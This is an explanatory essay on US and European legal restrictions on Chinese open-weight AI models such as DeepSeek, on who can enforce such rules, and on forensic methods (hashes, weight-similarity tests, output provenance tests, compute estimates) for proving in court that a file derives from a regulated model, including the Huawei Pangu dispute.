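The US defence authorisation act for 2026 names the developer instead of the app. Section 1532 (reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*) gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems. The term means any AI, or successor AI, developed by DeepSeek. It also includes AI developed by High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or by any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent.

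The section does not mention hosting, so moving R1 to an American cloud does not exempt it. Contractors may not use covered AI to perform a contract with the department, but they may use it for other customers. The Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism. A parallel instruction in section 6604 applies to intelligence agencies, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

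Modified models are harder to classify. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. That model is covered because DeepSeek developed it, although it started from American weights. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity trained R1 further to answer questions that are censored in China and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity could argue that it developed this version, and the government would have trouble relying on the word "successor", because a successor is covered only if DeepSeek or High Flyer developed it. A cautious contractor would avoid both models.

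The section only requires the Secretary to "consider" guidance against other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and contractors have to stop using those companies' models only if he issues it. WilmerHale and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe the section too broadly, as also prohibiting AI from those four countries in general.

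Later proposals would cover more. According to MeriTalk, the No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies, with some exceptions, from using AI made by companies with ties to foreign adversaries. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals from 2026. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model, so an American company could lose federal customers because of a component those customers never see.

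The other is section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027. According to Zhou, it names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and covers "derivative models" substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. That definition would settle the question about R1 1776. It would also require contractors to know which developers' model outputs a supplier had trained on. The section was still a proposal in October.

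The same bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), contains an American version of the EU's distinction. Its section on competition in procurement defines an "artificial intelligence application" as any software, hardware or service that uses AI, and separately defines a "foundation model" as a widely applicable model with at least a billion parameters. A phone with a small model inside could therefore be an AI application without containing a foundation model.

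### The Hawley bill

Procurement rules do not apply to private citizens. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much broader restriction on 29 January 2025, days after R1 came out. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would have prohibited "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment.

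TechInformed (2025) concluded that the bill would have barred Americans from downloading models such as R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million, or $100 million for companies. The prison term is correct for a wilful violation of the import ban, but the $100 million fine is for violating another part of the bill, which forbids Americans to do AI research with Chinese organisations or exchange research information with them. An unintentional violation of the import ban could still have led to a civil penalty under export control law of up to $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction.

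A download is less certain to count as an "importation", because the bill doesn't define the word. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a trade agency with power over imported "articles" could not block digital files sent from Pakistan, because articles are material things. But Hawley's bill covers "technology" and "intellectual property", which people often send electronically, so a court would probably have applied it to someone in Chicago who downloaded R1 from a server in China.

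If that person had used a server in Virginia instead, nothing would have crossed the border at that moment. Prosecutors could have charged whoever brought the first copy into the country, if they could find them. The bill did not prohibit possessing or running a model, so copies that arrived before the ban would have stayed legal, and an American host could have kept offering them.

The bill was far broader for hardware. It defined technology to include processors, memory and "any other hardware" assembled to run AI, which, read literally, covers an iPhone assembled in China. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could hurt America's own technical position.

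Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025) reports that the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee with no cosponsors and no House companion bill. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

### Models that arrive with a device

A person can also receive weights without asking for them. Google's Chrome browser downloads weights.bin, a file of about 4 GB that holds a small model called Gemini Nano, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Chrome silently downloads 4GB AI model to your device without permission*. The privacy researcher Alexander Hanff drew attention to the download. Chrome uses the model to rephrase text, warn about scams and organise tabs, according to PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*. Chrome downloads the file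 to any computer with suitable hardware if the browser's AI features are on, which they are by default.

According to Google's documentation, Chrome may download models in the background. In That Privacy Guy's *Google quietly removes on-device AI privacy claim*, Hanff reports that the head of Chrome responded to his criticism by saying users could opt out. Hanff believes that installing the models without consent is unlawful in Europe.

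Chrome users who don't know about the model file that the browser downloads control the disk it is on, but they lack the knowledge that possession normally requires. Once they read about the file and find its folder, they probably possess the model. If a law banned that model, they would have to delete the file and stop Chrome from downloading it again. Phone and car manufacturers may lock the storage so that the owner can use the model but not copy or remove it. A court might say that such an owner controls the device but not the weights.

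Selling a device with weights on it fits the English definition of "distribute" better than emailing the file does, because the seller parts with a copy. If Chrome downloads Gemini Nano onto a new laptop after the sale, Google distributes the model, not the shop. But someone who later resells that laptop hands over 4 GB of weights, probably without knowing it. If Getty wins its broad argument on appeal in England, businesses that import phones with a model inside could also be dealing in infringing copies, at least after they have reason to believe the copies infringe.

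Carrying a laptop out of the United States exports everything on it that is subject to the EAR. This has little effect for Gemini Nano today, since no export control entry lists weights and a licence exception covers most personal baggage. But a future control on weights with no minimum size would apply to almost every traveller with a recent laptop. Lawmakers could exempt models inside consumer products, but they would then have to deal with people who buy a product to copy its weights.

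### Who can enforce a product rule

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | An app's name and publisher | Websites, and other apps that use the same weights |
| Importers | Physical goods and suppliers' declarations | Downloads |
| Procurement officers | What a supplier discloses about its product | Private customers, and models the supplier doesn't know about |
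| Model-hosting sites | Uploaded files and their descriptions | Renamed copies, torrents and private transfers |
| Cloud hosts | Models in their own catalogues | Most files that customers load themselves, and customers' own hardware |

App stores can act fastest because two companies control most phone downloads. The Digital Services Act also lets a regulator send notices to a site like Hugging Face, but Berlin's complaint would not have worked there because it concerned DeepSeek's transfers of personal data, and a weight file does not transfer personal data.

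Governments can readily enforce rules on car software through importers. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars the import and sale of connected cars with certain communications or automated-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027. Importers and manufacturers must declare that they comply. The rule exempts most open-source software, which it defines by the availability of human-readable source code. Published weights are not source code, so a carmaker could not safely assume that the exemption covers them.

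Procurement officers have the most leverage, since they can demand to know what is in a product and refuse to pay for it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that Congress did much the same with Huawei and ZTE equipment in its defence act for 2019. But a model inside a product is harder to find than a Huawei radio on a tower. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that companies can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Airbnb's customers had no reason to connect its customer-service assistant with Alibaba until Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the assistant relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

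Cloud hosts and model-hosting sites handle the weights more directly, and a government could order them to drop a named model. No US or European restriction on DeepSeek had required this by October 2026, when Zhou reported that Chinese open-weight models remained broadly legal in the American commercial market. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told CNBC that the US government could restrict what it and its suppliers use, but that it was "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open models, according to remarks reproduced on Slashdot.

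Product rules also do little about people who use a model as a tool and never sell it. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Suspending downloads of DeepSeek's phone app would not have stopped such a tool, because it doesn't need the app.

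## Proving that a file is a regulated model

The public learned which model was behind Airbnb's assistant because the company's chief executive named it. If a company denies using a restricted model, an investigator has to identify the model from its weights or, without access to them, from its answers. The methods range from an exact check of every byte to statistical tests on the model's answers. None of them measures training compute, which California and the EU use to decide which models their rules cover.

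### Exact copies

SHA-256 is the usual way to compute a file's hash, or fingerprint. It always gives the same 256-bit code for the same file. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code. The chance that two particular files share a code by accident is about one in 10^77.

An ordinary computer can hash a 140 GB model in minutes, and Hugging Face displays the hash of each large file it hosts. An investigator needs only the original model's hash to check a copy, so a developer could register a secret model with a regulator without handing over the weights. American courts are used to this kind of evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes.

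A hash match is close to conclusive, but a mismatch proves almost nothing, because quantizing the model or fine-tuning it for one step completely changes the hash. Investigators could collect the hashes of popular quantized copies and hash each block of weights separately so that edited labels don't affect the result. To identify a fine-tuned copy, they need a test that tolerates small changes in the weights.

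### Comparing two sets of weights

Training a model from scratch starts with random numbers and adjusts them gradually, while fine-tuning starts with an already trained model's weights. Related models therefore keep similarities that separately trained models lack. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to disprove, is that the two models started from independent random numbers. Two models can be independent in this sense even if their developers used identical training data.

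Each layer of a Llama-type model contains thousands of small calculating units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units makes no difference to the model's answers, so which unit performs which function is a matter of chance. The test compares every unit in one model with every unit in the same layer of the other and finds the pairing with the greatest total similarity. The units normally pair in order (1 with 1, 2 with 2) if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, and in no particular order if the models are unrelated.

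The test statistic measures how closely the pairing follows the original order:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer's units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 of the other model. The differences are 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 26, and r is −0.3. If every unit paired with the one in the same position, r would be 1.

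With five units, chance would produce a perfect pairing once in 120 attempts. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, so a perfect pairing by chance is practically impossible. Zhu and colleagues convert r into a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis is true. They then combine the p-values from all 32 layers.

They tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B design and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The table shows some of their comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

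| Other model | Origin | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Meta trained it separately | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Fine-tuned from the first LLaMA | 0.16 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Fine-tuned from Llama 2 | Less than 10^−307 |
| Llemma | Llama 2 after 750 billion more training tokens | Less than 10^−307 |

The test distinguishes the two Vicunas, which share a name and a purpose, by their base models. Llemma's extra training equalled 37.5 percent of Llama 2's, above the European Commission's one-third threshold for a new provider. A model can therefore have a new provider under EU law and still be easy to trace. Zhu and colleagues also linked miqu, the leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B, even though only quantized copies of miqu had leaked.

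To check for false alarms, researchers trained two models with the same design and data but different random starts and data orders. The p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, so the test did not flag the similarly trained models as copies.

Pruning removes layers or units, so the simple comparison fails. A second test pairs the units twice, using two different sets of internal values, and checks whether the pairings agree. It identified which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when making the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This test lacks the first one's mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were distributed as p-values should be.

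Neither test shows which model came first, or whether both came from a common ancestor. This matters when the restricted model is itself a derivative. If a law restricted miqu, which Mistral derived from Llama 2 70B, every fine-tuned Llama 2 70B would match it, so an investigator would also have to show that the file contained Mistral's changes.

### Merged and compressed copies

Later tools can partly separate a model's own changes from those of its parents. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) samples weights at fixed positions and finds the mixture of known models that best fits them. The maker of one merged model had published its recipe as 36, 34 and 30 percent of three parents. The tool estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent, but it did not certify the model as a merge because two of the parents were so similar. Such estimates could help apply a law that set a minimum share for a restricted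 model, but the investigator has to supply a list of possible parents.

The same tool recognises quantized files. It read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB copy of Mistral 7B in a popular 4-bit format and measured a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. But at 4 bits or fewer, it cannot distinguish a quantized copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. If a law treated the two differently, the tool could prove where the file came from but not which rule applied.

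*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measured how much its lineage score falls when small GPT-2 models are modified. The average score was 0.999 after quantization, 0.998 after merging in an adapter, 0.980 after light fine-tuning and 0.937 after pruning. Each average comes from only three to nine files.

Tools can also disagree about whether one model derives from another. SOLAR is a 48-layer model whose makers stacked layers from the 32-layer Mistral 7B. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match because the layer counts differed. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, worked out that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. A "no match" result from one tool is therefore weak evidence that a file does not derive from a regulated model.

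### Testing a model through its answers

If the suspect model runs on someone else's server, the investigator may only be able to send it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares the suspect's outputs with those of a possible parent and of unrelated models. The test classifies the suspect as derived if it resembles the parent significantly more than the unrelated models do. On two collections totalling more than 600 models, with up to four billion weights each, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. It is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but 5 to 10 percent of the models it classified as derived were not.

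Similarity between two models' predictions is an unreliable sign that one was derived from the other, because developers train on much the same text. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of LLaMA, which was trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. A model tends to memorise recent passages slightly better than earlier ones. The original developer takes passages from its training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether the later passages score higher. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model should not assign systematically higher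 probabilities to the later passages, even if it was trained on the same data.

The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.02 across 100 passages, but across 78,000 it would produce one that large only about once in 100 million attempts. The researchers used about 100,000 tokens of queries for most tests of Pythia, a family of research models, and five million for OLMo, another family. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of 10^−8 or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

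The test works best when the suspect model's probability for each token is available, but the researchers could also estimate probabilities from its replies. They can also work from the model's text alone, without prompting it. One version of this needs several hundred thousand tokens of its output. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer must repeat the last part of its own model's training several times with the data in a different order.

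Attempts to disguise a model's origin can weaken all of these tests. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs only the suspect model's text replies, assumes that no one has made such an attempt.

### Distilled models

Weight comparisons cannot detect distillation, because a student model need not share any weights with its teacher. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, the two are independent. For example, DeepSeek made a model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and comparing the weights would link that model to Llama, not to R1.

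Comparing outputs might show that a student model resembles its teacher, but training on the same web text can produce the same resemblance. A developer can prepare by watermarking its model's answers, which means slightly favouring certain words in a secret pattern. In research cited by Zhu and colleagues, student models learned such a pattern but lost it after further fine-tuning. The teacher's logs and the student's training records are therefore still the best evidence.

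### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers vary, for four matrices in every layer. Plotted from the first layer to the last, the results form four curves for each model. The correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen's averaged 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group concluded that Huawei had expanded the smaller model into a larger one and trained it further.

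Huawei denied this the next day, saying it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, 2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei said its team had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That could explain the notice, which is evidence about the code, not the weights.

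The fingerprint uses much less information than Zhu and colleagues' test. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so each curve has only 48 points, and neighbouring points tend to be similar. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a score of 0.927 is less striking than it looks when compared with the range for most pairs. Developers who use similar designs and training methods might get similar curves without copying any weights.

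In a later comparison by Zhang and Goldstein, the method detected 99.2 percent of related models with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. This result makes the accusation more credible but does not prove it. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) also lists a press report of a former employee's claim that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

The GitHub page was deleted or lost, but The Decoder found it in a web archive. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models of "unclear origin".

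Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei could have built on it lawfully if it kept the required notices. Whether a model was built on Qwen would matter more under the Senate's proposal on defence contractors, which covers models derived from Alibaba's, because a supplier could lose a contract over the same kind of evidence.

### What a court would need

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether an expert's method has been tested, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether other specialists accept it. English criminal courts also consider whether an expert has allowed for a method's margin of uncertainty.

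The published error rates come from small samples. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs, but a method with a true error rate of nearly 3 percent could get the same result by chance. They report that Hugging Face has 2.9 million model repositories. If an agency scanned them all with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would wrongly flag about 29,000. A match from such a scan is only a lead, but other evidence would support a match on a laptop seized from someone who had bought stolen weights.

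Error rates also depend on who chose the test cases. *Spanner* (2026) lists results for 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, and Zhang and Goldstein's comparison includes some of the same methods. Both columns show the share of related models detected at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Method | Test cases in *Spanner* | Test cases in Zhang and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef, which compares weights | 86.7% | 94.3% |
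| REEF, which compares internal activity | 30% | 63.4% |

An expert who quoted only the better column would mislead the court.

Tiny p-values can also mislead. Zhang and Goldstein report one of about 10^−20,806 for a model they had retrained themselves. That figure rules out coincidence, but it does not rule out a mislabelled file or a bug in the program, which are both vastly more likely than coincidence. A p-value is also not the probability that the accused is innocent. Even a certain match does not show who put the file on a computer or whether they knew what it was.

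The defence must be able to repeat the test. It can download the reference weights of a published model, but the developer of a secret model would have to let an independent expert examine the weights under a confidentiality order. The accused might also suspect the developer of altering the reference to create a match. A developer could prevent this by filing a hash of its weights with a regulator when training ends, so that the court could check the reference against it. For the training-order test, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

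Investigators also need a chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence and when. They can copy a seized disk, hash the copy at once and run every test on it. A hosted model is harder to preserve because its operator can replace it between two prompts. Investigators should log every prompt and reply with its time, and ask a court to order the operator to keep the weights.

### Training compute

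A file of weights contains the result of training but no record of how much computation the training took. The largest of the original LLaMA models has 65 billion weights and Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion, so the files are nearly the same size. Meta trained the older model on 1.4 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion. At six operations per weight per token, training took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations for the older model and 6.3 × 10^24 for the newer one, more than eleven times as many. Each training step overwrites the previous weights, so no one can count the steps from the final weights. A developer's internal checkpoints often include a step counter, but published copies usually omit it.

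Counting all of a model's weights can overstate its training compute. Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights, about 16 billion of Pangu's 72 billion. Huawei's documentation gives 13 trillion training tokens, which implies about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Using all 72 billion weights would give 5.6 × 10^24. If HonestAGI was right that Pangu was derived from Qwen, the total should also include Qwen's training, which would add roughly 1.6 × 10^24. An investigator may therefore need to find out whether a model was derived from another before calculating its compute.

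Without the developer's token count, an investigator can estimate compute from chip use. Suppose cloud bills show 60 million hours on H100 chips. At half the chips' peak speed, that is about 1.07 × 10^26 operations, just above California's threshold. At 40 percent, it is about 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The bills alone would not settle the case, especially if the developer said it had spent some of the hours on failed experiments. Training logs would usually show the actual speed and the number of steps.

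A dishonest developer could falsify its logs. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep regular checkpoints and detailed training records. An inspector could then rerun a randomly chosen stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether it led to the next.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test is a less demanding but partial check. When they applied it to a Pythia model, they found strong evidence that its developers had trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation. The test could also confirm that a model was trained on the listed data in the listed order. It would not reveal further training that the developer had left off the list, which a developer trying to stay under a threshold would want to hide.
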